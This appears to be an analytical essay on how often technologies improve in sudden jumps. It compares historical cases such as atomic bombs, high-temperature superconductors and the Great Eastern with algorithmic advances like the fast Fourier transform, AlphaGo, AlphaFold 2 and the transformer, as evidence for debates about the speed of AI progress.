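| Explosive | Cost of energy equal to one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
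| Early atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| Planned American weapons, 2013 | $400 |

These figures are rough. The cost of building one more early bomb comes from an anecdote about an admiral who asked a pilot whether he knew the price of his cargo. The conventional prices cover only the explosive material, while the nuclear ones cover the whole weapon. The 2013 plan may include refurbished bombs. But if the table is approximately right, the first nuclear weapons saved little or no money over conventional explosives, and the large fall in cost came over the following decades.

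Cost per unit of energy also leaves out the cost of delivery. A single aircraft could deliver Fat Man, whereas dropping 20,000 tons of TNT would have taken a huge fleet. The gain in energy per kilogram therefore had great military value, and a full comparison would have to include aircraft and crews.

A new idea and new spending together made the atomic bomb possible. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, but no amount of spending would have produced the same result with chemical explosives, because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy per kilogram than chemical ones. AI Impacts attributes the jump mainly to that difference in energy, rather than to the chain reaction that many people think of first.

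The United States started trying to build a nuclear bomb almost as soon as it realised that one was feasible. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* infers that such a weapon was already worth its cost before it was discovered to be feasible, so in that sense there was an overhang.

Even so, the discovery of nuclear fission did not produce the gain in explosive power at one stroke. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. In between, thousands of people had to learn how to produce suitable uranium and plutonium and how to set them off. Anyone tracking only the power of explosives would have seen no sign of this work until the first test.

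### A warmer superconductor

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only when it is cold enough. The first one discovered, mercury, had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin, or about −269 °C. Over the next 75 years the record temperature rose slowly, and physicists took a 1957 theory to mean that no superconductor could work above about 30 kelvin.

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller announced a ceramic that superconducted at about 35 kelvin. They had given up on the usual metal alloys three years earlier to concentrate on oxides. In 1987 a related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, superconducted at about 93 kelvin. At the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, that 58-kelvin rise would have taken about 141 years instead of one.

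The record temperature for superconductivity jumped because of a new idea that was cheap compared with the Manhattan Project. The first material based on the idea was only 26 years ahead of the trend, a lead that AI Impacts does not consider robust. The large jump came when researchers tried other materials of the same family, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin. An idea can therefore lead to a large jump even if its first version is only modestly better than what came before.

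Grace counted a fairly sharp change of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, more rapid progress is likely to follow a jump.

The 2.7-fold rise in temperature mattered in practice because it allowed the new superconductors to be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvin and is much cheaper than the liquid helium that older ones needed. But the new ceramics were brittle and hard to make into wire, so hospital scanners mostly kept using the older alloys.

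### The largest ship in the world

The Great Eastern, a ship Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed to carry passengers to the Far East, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts has no complete record of ship sizes, so it compares the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's largest ships. That is a reasonable substitute, because three years earlier the largest ship of any kind was only about 4 percent heavier than the navy's largest.

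The Great Eastern never found enough traffic to the Far East to fill it, so it carried passengers across the Atlantic, where rival ships were faster. When it hit a rock and tore open its hull, no dry dock in the United States was large enough to repair it. After years of losses its owners sold it, and it later laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable. By many measures, about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

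As far as Grace can tell, the ship existed because Brunel thought it would be good. Neither a scientific discovery nor a sudden demand for huge ships explains the jump. Shipowners wanted profit and had little reason to maximise size, so someone with enough money and ambition could beat the record by a wide margin.

The Paris Gun is similar. Germany used it in 1918 to shell Paris from 75 miles away, and its shells rose about 25 miles into the air. They carried little explosive, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun could hit nothing smaller than a city. Its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace thinks such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone considered it worth building.

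These cases support Christiano's principle that neglected metrics are more likely to jump. Sixteen of the trends measure a feature of a product, such as a ship's size, that is not its main purpose. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job had two jumps between them, neither as large as a century of progress.

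The comparison is weaker than it looks, because so many of the jumps come from ships and buildings, and both count as features. Grace also lists the effect of effort on jumps as a question for future work. The speed of crossing the Atlantic is one important exception. Shipping companies had competed over it for about eighty years, with a special title for the fastest liner, yet four of the ten large jumps involved sending people, messages or weapons across that ocean.

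### Aircraft and the first version that works

Yudkowsky used aircraft and nuclear weapons to argue that gradual development need not produce gradual effects. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of their September exchange, he grants that an almost self-sustaining nuclear reactor existed one hour before Fermi's succeeded. He says the Wright brothers also built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but not ones that "flew but 80% slower".

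He concludes that people can always find a precursor in hindsight, and that this proves little. He thinks two technologies can be nearly the same and still have very different effects, as with chimpanzees and humans. He asks which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 percent of Amazon's value.

He is right that a device that works can differ in kind from one that almost works. But the first version that works may still be worse than the technology it will replace. The Wright brothers' Flyer could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if the Flyer could have kept up that speed across the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend. Even that estimate is generous, because it compares the Flyer's top speed with the ships' average.

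Early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet. Over the next sixteen years they became faster and flew further, but this did not affect the transatlantic speed record until they could cover about 1,600 miles without landing. Although aeroplanes had improved gradually, the record jumped in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best liner.

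Christiano makes a similar point in a later discussion with Ngo and colleagues. The Wright Flyer had to improve a lot before it mattered, and he thinks this is closely related to why so few people were working on flight. As aircraft improved, flight came to look more like an industry.

AI Impacts generally answers that an important new invention should also raise some broader metric. Crossing the Atlantic is such a metric for aircraft, but it jumped only fourfold, and long after the first flight. For the atomic bomb, one such metric is the energy of explosives, which jumped 2,400-fold with one of the first atomic bombs made. On this evidence, the Wright brothers are a poor example for Yudkowsky and the bomb is a very good one. One commenter on the debate observed that even Little Boy, the crude and inefficient bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, was far more powerful than any conventional bomb.

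The broader metric confirms a jump after it has happened but may give no warning. Tracking rockets separately could have provided one before the intercontinental missile, because rockets had been improving faster than aircraft. A missile that coasts across the Atlantic without power has to travel at about 7,000 knots, even on the shortest route, while the fastest aircraft in the earlier record averaged 288 knots. It was therefore possible to predict that the record would leap more than twentyfold once rockets had enough range to make the crossing.

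Another commenter doubts that such findings help much with AI, because historians with enough archives and hindsight can make almost any development look continuous by finding a specialist who saw some number rising. The commenter would instead ask whether the change was sudden for the people it affected, such as Japan's rulers when large foreign ships arrived. That is a better test of how much warning people get, but it doesn't show whether the technology itself jumped, because steady progress can surprise a society that ignored it.

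### A count that did not look for jumps

Because AI Impacts searched for jumps, its figures cannot show how often an ordinary technology has one. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate this using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology. The list's editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps when they compiled it, and it includes candles, condoms and roller coasters as well as rockets and radar.

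Sempere read briefly about each of 50 technologies, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its history contained a jump. He found that 19 probably had one, 13 might have, and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps big (24 percent of the 50). If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, about 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8 percent, had a large and robust jump.

The assumption of one third has some support. A reader noted that AI Impacts had already studied eight of the technologies. Sempere had listed a plausible big jump for seven of these and a possible medium one for the eighth. AI Impacts found jumps in three of the eight, all large and robust. Three out of seven or eight is a little more than a third, though the sample is tiny.

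Sempere warned that his interest in jumps may lead him to see too many of them, and he suggested pooling several people's judgements. But he thinks AI Impacts is too strict and can miss real jumps where the records are poor. His example is the fall in book prices after the printing press.

Another reader went through the 12 big jumps and questioned about half. Sempere counted the rise of petroleum, for instance, but use of any product can soar when it replaces a worse one. The reader thought the relevant question was whether people suddenly became much better at heating their homes or travelling long distances. Sempere also listed the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern chips possible, though it was at first slower and less reliable than its rival. A third commenter cited data showing that computing power per dollar grew at almost the same rate before and after the MOSFET appeared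 in 1959.

### What base rate to use

The two studies give several rates, and they answer different questions:

| Question | AI Impacts | Sempere |
|---|---|---|
| How many trends or technologies ever had a large, robust jump? | 32% | about 8% |
| How likely is one in a given year? | 0.1% | about 0.1% |
| How much of all progress came from such jumps? | 14% | not estimated |

Grace wrote in 2020 that jumps were more common than she had previously thought, though still not very common. Sempere did not choose his cases for their jumps, so his figure is the better starting point for a technology we know nothing else about. It suggests a chance of about one in ten that the technology will ever make a jump equal to a century of progress at the previous rate. Four of AI Impacts' ten large jumps were also tenfold gains, so the chance of a jump that is both that large and tenfold is perhaps one in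 twenty-five.

The yearly rate is less useful for AI because it averages over long periods in which many technologies hardly changed, whereas AI progresses a lot in a year. The 14 percent figure accounts for this by measuring progress instead of time, but AI Impacts' choice of cases probably makes it too high.

Jumps measured in years of progress, such as a century's worth, are also hard to compare with a tenfold gain. A tenfold saving in training computation would equal well under ten years of progress, the smallest jump that AI Impacts counted. The fast-moving trends it studied, such as the capacity of transatlantic cables and the energy of particle accelerators, had no jumps above that minimum, but they could have had many smaller ones. The study therefore cannot show how often a fast-moving field gets a sudden tenfold gain.

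Sempere raised his estimates for AI to about a 30 percent chance of a large, robust jump at some point, and about a 2 percent chance each year if AI is the kind of technology that has one. Together these imply a chance of about 0.6 percent a year. He admitted he had no principled method for the adjustment.

A reader argued for a lower probability when the question is whether AI will jump just as it reaches human level, because a jump at one particular moment is much less likely than a jump at any time in a field's history. The reader also said that many people have worked on AI for decades and have probably found most of the easy gains. Finally, the reader said that physicists could see in advance why a nuclear bomb would be so powerful, but knew of nothing comparable in AI. This last argument is the weakest, because nobody could have pointed to fission before its discovery in 1938 either.

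## Computer algorithms: from the fast Fourier transform to AlphaFold 2

In computing, a fast-moving field, some single ideas have clearly brought gains far above tenfold. These gains are easier to check than jumps in ships or explosives, because anyone can compare the number of operations the old and new methods need.

### The fast Fourier transform

A Fourier transform takes a list of measurements, such as the air pressure at successive instants of a recording, and works out how strong each frequency is. For $N$ measurements $x_0$ to $x_{N-1}$, the result for frequency $k$ is

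$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

Each result uses all $N$ measurements and there are $N$ results, so following the formula directly takes about $N^2$ multiplications.

In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a much faster method. It splits the list into its even-numbered and odd-numbered measurements, transforms each half, and combines the two answers, which takes only about $N$ further operations. Transforming half a list directly takes a quarter as many operations as transforming the whole list, so transforming both halves takes half as many. The method then splits each half in the same way, and so on until every list contains a single number. There are $\log_2 N$ rounds of halving, and each adds about $N$ operations, so the total is about $N \log_2 N$.

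For $N = 2^{20}$, or 1,048,576 measurements, the direct method takes about 1.1 trillion operations and the fast one about 21 million. Ignoring constant factors, the gain is

$$\frac{N^2}{N\log_2 N} = \frac{1{,}048{,}576}{20} \approx 52{,}000$$

The gain is about 100-fold with 1,024 measurements and about 11-fold with 64. The direct method is slow because it repeats multiplications whose results it could reuse, and it repeats more of them as the list gets longer.

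Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out essentially the same method as Cooley and Tukey around 1805, while calculating the orbits of asteroids, but it was published only after his death and few people noticed. For most of the next 160 years it would have made little difference, since nobody could transform a million numbers by any method. Once computers could, the gain was an overhang, meaning that it was available but not yet used.

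A program that uses the Fourier transform speeds up much less than the transform itself does. By Amdahl's law, a program that spends half its time on Fourier transforms can at most double in speed.

### How often algorithms leap

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to find out how typical such gains are. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if, in the worst case, the number of steps it needed grew more slowly with the size of the problem than it did for earlier algorithms.

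About half the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, typically because the first algorithm took exponentially many steps and a later one did not. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, so most of the gain came from one or two large improvements.

One family finds the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum, a problem that comes up in genetics. Ulf Grenander proposed it in 1977 with a brute-force solution. Three improvements followed within five years:

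| Improvement | Growth in steps | Gain for a million numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Grenander's second algorithm | $n^3$ to $n^2$ | 1,000,000 |
| Shamos's algorithm | $n^2$ to $n \log n$ | about 50,000 |
| Kadane's algorithm, 1982 | $n \log n$ to $n$ | about 20 |

Together, the algorithms in this series made the calculation a trillion times shorter. Kadane's algorithm was the last, since any method has to read each of the $n$ numbers at least once. By comparison, hardware became about 30,000 times faster over thirty years, according to a blog post by the Computing Community Consortium (2024).

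Sherry and Thompson also calculated that, between 1940 and 2019, an algorithm that took $n^3$ steps had a 1.55 percent chance each year of being replaced by one that took $n^2$. For $n^2$ to $n$, the chance was 0.5 percent. Either improvement cuts the number of steps more than tenfold on any problem with more than ten items. Both rates are well above the 0.1 percent a year that AI Impacts found for large jumps in technology generally, though the two studies count different things.

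These large steps mostly do not contradict the argument about optimised systems. The first algorithm in a family was often a brute-force method that nobody had tried to improve, and Grenander replaced his own within two years. The share of known families that improved also fell, from 34 percent in the 1970s to less in later decades. Some families had reached the mathematical optimum. In others the easy ideas may have run out, though researchers may also have turned to approximate methods, which the survey leaves out.

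The finding that algorithms improve in a few large steps is also partly a result of how the survey measures progress. It does not count a threefold speedup on problems of every size, a reduction in memory use, or the spreading of work over more processors, so a thousand small improvements of that kind would appear as no progress.

### Linear programming: thousands of times faster in many steps

Improvements of that kind account for most of the progress in linear programming, which finds the best plan that satisfies a set of constraints, such as the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient. In 1947 a diet problem with 77 variables took 120 person-days to solve by hand. Airlines and oil companies now solve problems with millions of variables.

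*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that between 1988 and 2004 the software became about 3,300 times faster, and that faster machines added a further factor of about 1,600. Robert Bixby helped write two of the leading programs, CPLEX and Gurobi, so he was partly measuring his own work. He attributes the software gain to several separate advances. Programmers adapted a variant called the dual simplex method to general use, found better rules for choosing each step, learned to skip the zeros that fill most large problems, and improved a rival family of methods called barrier methods.

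The slides *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015) report solution times for one production-planning problem with about 1.6 million variables. On the same computer, the 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days to solve it, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59 seconds. All three versions used the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, so programmers made the software about 43,500 times faster on this problem without replacing its basic method.

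In the mid-1980s the prevailing view was that linear-programming software had progressed about as far as it could. It had been under development for almost forty years, and companies had tuned it to particular machines, so it appeared to be optimised. Yet it later improved more than a thousandfold. People can therefore badly misjudge how much a mature technology can still improve, even if the improvement then comes in several steps.

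The 1998 release of CPLEX alone made integer programming more than ten times faster. Integer programming is a harder version of linear programming in which some answers must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline flies. Bixby measured the speed-up by running twelve versions of CPLEX on 1,892 real problems. From the first version to the last, the gains multiply to more than 29,000, an average of about 2.5 times per release.

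For about thirty years, mathematicians had published ideas for integer programming that commercial programs did not use. In 1998 the CPLEX team set out to add as many of them as possible at once. Bixby lists nine kinds of cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. The new generation of programs also used a dozen quick ways to look for a good first solution and had better rules for organising the search. Someone who installed the new version got a tenfold gain in a day, but the gain came from many ideas combined.

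Some components seem to provide a tenfold speedup on their own. When Bixby and his colleague Edward Rothberg switched off presolve, the stage that simplifies a problem before the main search, the software became about ten times slower on average. Cutting planes mattered even more. But presolve is a collection of small tricks, so the result depends on what counts as one component.

A feature's contribution also depends on which other features are running. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, explain that nobody can neatly divide the credit because some features help each other and others overlap. For example, removing one variable from a problem can allow another step to remove more. When features overlap and researchers switch one off, the rest make up for part of the loss. Switching off features one at a time can therefore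 overstate or understate their separate contributions.

Algorithms can improve far more on individual problems than they do on average. Koch and colleagues found that from 2001 to 2020 algorithms for linear programming became about nine times faster and those for integer programming about fifty times. Yet one integer problem that took more than 32 hours in the older test took 2.7 seconds in the newer one. Of that 43,725-fold gain, the faster computer accounts for perhaps a factor of twenty. The new program explored only one branch of possible solutions, while the old one had to explore 28,354. Many techniques exploit a structure that only some problems have, so a technique that greatly speeds up one problem may not help with another.

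### Chess engines

Chess ratings give a convenient measure of progress in a whole system. If player A has a rating $D$ points higher than player B, then

$$\frac{\text{A's expected score}}{\text{B's expected score}} = 10^{D/400}$$

so a tenfold advantage is 400 points. Grace's 2013 review, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades, with perhaps half of that coming from faster hardware. At that pace a tenfold advantage takes eight years. Christiano used chess engines as an example of smooth progress in his debate with Yudkowsky.

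In 2020 the developers of Stockfish, the strongest open-source chess engine, added a small neural network to judge positions, a job that hand-written rules had done before. Yu Nasu had invented this kind of network two years earlier for shogi (Japanese chess). The network was slower than the rules, so Stockfish examined fewer positions per second, but it judged them better. The change was initially worth about 80 to 100 Elo points, or about two years of ordinary progress. A 100-point gain multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to its opponent's by 1.8.

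AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, was a much more radical departure. It learned chess entirely by playing against itself, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate games, and overtook Stockfish after a few hours. In a 1,000-game match published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. This is a lead of about 50 rating points, or a year of progress on the old trend. AlphaZero also played on specialised chips that Stockfish could not use. Strong engines draw most of their games, which narrows the measured gap between them, but even so AlphaZero differed from earlier engines much more in method than in strength.

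### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Yudkowsky cites DeepMind's AlphaGo as a real discontinuity. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, five games to none, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Many experts had thought such a win was about ten years away.

Grace's review found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a free move that the stronger player gives the weaker one to even the game. AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone, one of the two best commercial programs, four free moves and still won 77 percent of their games. Its lead was therefore somewhat more than four stones, or between four and six years of progress at the earlier rate, which is less than the ten years AI Impacts requires for its list.

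But the number of years depends on the trend. In a comment quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Gwern points out that progress in the older method, which searched through random continuations of the game, had stagnated before AlphaGo. The same lead amounts to many more years when measured against a stalled trend. More broadly, Gwern argues that a line drawn through old and new programs can look smooth only because somebody found a new method in time.

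More hardware during play explains only part of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone. On one machine with eight graphics chips, AlphaGo was rated 2,890, while Crazy Stone, on ordinary processors, was rated 1,929. AlphaGo's rating was 2,738 with two graphics chips and 2,181 with one. Using 176 graphics chips instead of eight added only 250 points. The larger difference was in training, which took about a month on 50 graphics chips. AlphaGo also had a larger team. Its paper had 20 authors, while Crazy Stone was mostly the work of one programmer, Rémi Coulom.

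This supports Christiano's reply to the example. He thinks AlphaGo looked sudden because too few people were working on Go to produce the intermediate versions, and he expects fewer such surprises once AI attracts trillions of dollars. The reply is plausible for Go, but it doesn't settle whether a well-funded field can also neglect the method that works.

AlphaGo had three main parts. A policy network suggested promising moves, a value network estimated who was winning, and quick simulated games, called playouts, gave a second estimate. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested the program without each of them:

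| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo, all three parts | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without playouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only | 1,517 |
| Playouts only | 1,457 |

No part would have beaten Crazy Stone on its own. But removing the least important one lowered AlphaGo's rating by 474 points, a fifteenfold change in the ratio of scores. The three losses add up to 2,000 points, twice AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone, so the parts must have depended on each other rather than contributing separately to that lead.

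A later version of AlphaGo is harder to reconcile with the gradual view. In 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo gained more than 600 Elo points from a residual network, a design that Microsoft researchers had published two years earlier for recognising images. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Each change multiplied the ratio of AlphaGo's expected score to its opponent's by about thirty, in a program that a strong team was already working hard to improve.

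The rating system is based on who wins, and a game of Go lasts about 200 moves, so a player whose moves are slightly better each time wins nearly every game. A modest improvement in judgement can produce a huge change in results, as with the chain of steps in Kremer's model of production. The residual network did not make AlphaGo's judgement thirty times better by any more direct measure. But for people who care about winning, results are the right measure, and by that measure single changes to an optimised system did bring more than a tenfold gain.

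AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go with the same method. AI Impacts, which had not investigated the claim, accepts that this may have been a discontinuity in the ability to play many games with one system, but asks whether anyone had put much effort into that metric before. If few people had, we learn more from AlphaZero about neglected metrics than about optimised ones.

### AlphaFold 2

Yudkowsky's other example from AI is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. In CASP, a contest held every two years, research groups predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 won in 2020 with a combined score of 244, while the runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, scored 91.

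The combined score measures how far a group stands above the average entry, so it exaggerates the difference in accuracy. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the program's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. AlphaFold 2 was therefore about three times as accurate as its nearest rival, enough to make many of its predictions as useful as laboratory measurements.

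On the hardest proteins, the winning group's median score out of 100 was about 40 in 2016, just under 60 in 2018, when the first AlphaFold took part, and 87 in 2020, when AlphaFold 2 won. A forecaster who extended the rise between 2016 and 2018 would have expected almost 80 in 2020, which puts AlphaFold 2 about a year ahead of that trend. But scores had hardly risen in the decade before 2016, so a forecaster who relied on that decade would have called the 2020 result an enormous leap.

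Jumper and colleagues also ran an ablation study, in which they removed or replaced components of the program and retrained it. Many different mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. One component handles the protein's three-dimensional geometry, and a procedure called recycling feeds the program's prediction back into it for refinement. Removing either one did limited damage, but removing both did much more because each could partly make up for the other, an overlap that solver developers had also found among their own components.

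The study tested design choices, so it leaves out much of what AlphaFold 2 depended on. The program learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. It also used large databases of related proteins from different species, that other groups had already used to infer which parts of a protein touch. Its networks relied on attention, the central mechanism of the transformer.

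DeepMind released all of this as one program, so biologists saw one jump. A laboratory that works in private for two years and then publishes will surprise its field even if its progress was steady, just as CPLEX users got thirty years of mathematics in one upgrade. The size of a jump at release is therefore poor evidence of how many ideas caused it. To find that out, researchers have to take the system apart or see how quickly others can rebuild it. Baker's group had only an outline of DeepMind's method, but within eight months it had built a program that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Most of the ingredients were evidently available to others, though somebody had to show which combination worked.

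### Why one computation can leap

A Fourier transform has a single correct answer, which both the slow and the fast method produce. Programmers can therefore replace one with the other without changing the rest of the program. All of the computing time is also spent in one procedure. If that procedure does needless work that grows with the size of the problem, removing that work can speed up the transform by any factor, given a large enough problem.

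A solver or a protein predictor contains many procedures, and improving one may require changing the others. Users also judge the system on a wide range of problems, and the improvement will help with only some of them. Accuracy, unlike the number of operations, also has a natural limit.

The exception is a system that spends nearly all its time on one computation. AI training comes close, because most of its arithmetic is matrix multiplication. The ordinary method for multiplying two square tables of numbers with $n$ rows takes about $n^3$ steps. An algorithm that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published in 1990 takes about $n^{2.38}$, which would be roughly 300 times fewer for 10,000 rows. But Sherry and Thompson know of no program that uses it or its successors. Its constant factors are too large for it to be practical. AI researchers have had more success designing models that need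 fewer multiplications or make better use of them.

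## The transformer: how much one architecture contributed to language models

The most successful redesign of this kind is the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, published in 2017. Nearly all leading language models now use some version of it. If any single advance in modern AI improved systems by more than a factor of ten, the transformer is the most likely candidate.

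### From recurrence to attention

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time. After each word, the network updates a fixed-size list of numbers that serves as its memory of the text so far. The most successful type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), dates from 1997 and has gates that control what stays in the memory. Even with these gates, information from the start of a long passage has to remain in the memory through hundreds of updates to affect a prediction at the end.

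Attention gives the network direct access to earlier words. To continue "The keys to the old cabinet", the network calculates how relevant each earlier word is and weights it accordingly. It can then use "keys" to predict "are", however many words come in between. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to a recurrent translation network in 2014, and Vaswani and colleagues later kept the attention but removed the recurrence.

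The transformer made training much easier to run in parallel. A recurrent network cannot process the 500th word of a text until it has processed the 499th, because each word updates a memory used to process the next. A transformer has no such memory, and the whole training text already exists, so it can process every word at once. This suits graphics chips, which do thousands of calculations simultaneously. A transformer still has to produce new text one word at a time.

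In the original paper, the smaller of two transformers translated English into German better than Google's recurrent system, with about a seventh of the training computation. It needed about a third as much computation as Facebook's earlier translation network, which also had no recurrence. Even at the transformer's launch, the size of the gain depended on which system it was compared with.

### Why the gain has no fixed size

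To compare two designs, researchers usually look at the loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest falls as a power of the training computation $C$:

$$L - L_0 = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L_0$ is the unavoidable loss, $a$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is the scaling exponent, which determines how quickly extra computation reduces the loss. With an exponent of 0.093, ten times the computation removes 19 percent of the avoidable loss.

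The gain from a new design is the computation the old design needs to reach a given loss, divided by the computation the new one needs. If both have the same exponent, this ratio is the same at every scale. If the exponents differ, setting the two losses equal gives

$$\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}} = k\,C_{\text{old}}^{\,1-\alpha_{\text{old}}/\alpha_{\text{new}}}$$

where $k$ is a constant. When the new design has the larger exponent, the ratio keeps growing with scale. Suppose the old exponent is 0.06, the new one is 0.08, and the new design is twice as efficient in a small training run:

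| Operations the old design needs | Operations the new design needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | $5 \times 10^{17}$ | 2 |
| $10^{21}$ | $9 \times 10^{19}$ | 11 |
| $10^{24}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ | 63 |

The gain passes tenfold between the first row and the last only because developers train larger models, without any further invention. Someone who tested the design when it was new would have found a twofold improvement, much smaller than the gain they would have found years later with larger models.

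### The transformer against the LSTM

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for this effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training LSTMs and transformers on the same web text. The models had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. The scaling exponent was 0.067 for the LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers.

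The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes more training. When the researchers extended the curves to the amounts of computation developers used in 2017, they estimated a gain of about 77-fold.

Because loss responds so weakly to computation, a 77-fold saving would have given the transformer only about 25 percent less avoidable loss than an LSTM on the same computation budget. The computation used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so the saving equaled about three years of growth. AI Impacts' standard for a discontinuity requires ten years, so the transformer would not count as one on this metric.

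The gain then grew as training runs did. For the larger runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements they considered add up to a 3,360-fold saving over the LSTM. Because the gains multiply, the shares below refer to the logarithm of the total:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
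| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

The change of balance corrected a mistake about how to divide extra computation between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of it into larger models. With ten times the computation, a developer who followed their advice would have made the model 5.4 times as large and used only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow at the same rate, and they demonstrated this with a model named Chinchilla. This correction, too, helps larger runs more, because the two recommendations diverge as computation increases.

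These two scale-dependent changes, one architecture and one corrected recipe, account for 88 percent of the measured progress in algorithms. Developers applied them with more and more computation.

### What the refinements added

Researchers have kept refining the transformer since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues tested several of these refinements, along with the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training). In each test they replaced one component of a small modern transformer with an older alternative and measured how much more computation the model needed.

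Moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range saved a factor of 1.87, and simplifying that step saved a factor of 1.09. A modern optimiser saved 1.67, and a better way of representing word order saved 1.44. A newer activation function, the formula that shapes each artificial neuron's output, saved 1.17. Changing the schedule that controls the size of each adjustment during training made a difference of less than 5 percent.

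The refinements also overlapped. For the four that separate an early transformer from a modern one, the individual gains multiply to 3.55, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much computation. They compare reversing one refinement alone to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T did because its other parts no longer fit that engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

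This is what we would expect from the argument from limiting factors. Once a design is in wide use and many people are working on it, each refinement adds little. The large gain came from replacing the LSTM, which researchers had been refining for twenty years, with the transformer, which removed one of the LSTM's basic limits.

In the smallest training runs, however, even the change of architecture saved less than tenfold. Moving from the LSTM to the modern transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Later refinements account for a factor of 1.33 of that, so the transformer itself contributed a factor of about six.

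### How far to trust the extrapolation

Nobody has trained an LSTM on the scale of 2023's leading models, so the factor of 352 is extrapolated from small experiments. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes an earlier version of the estimate as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The result is very sensitive to the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the total saving would fall from 3,360 to 485 if the gap between the exponents were 25 percent smaller, and rise to 35,860 if it were 25 percent larger.

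The LSTM's exponent might also improve with better settings. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but few have tried to do the same for LSTMs, and equal effort might narrow the gap. On the other hand, counting operations leaves out the transformer's advantage in parallel training. An LSTM that performed the same number of operations could take far longer to train because it would leave much of the hardware idle.

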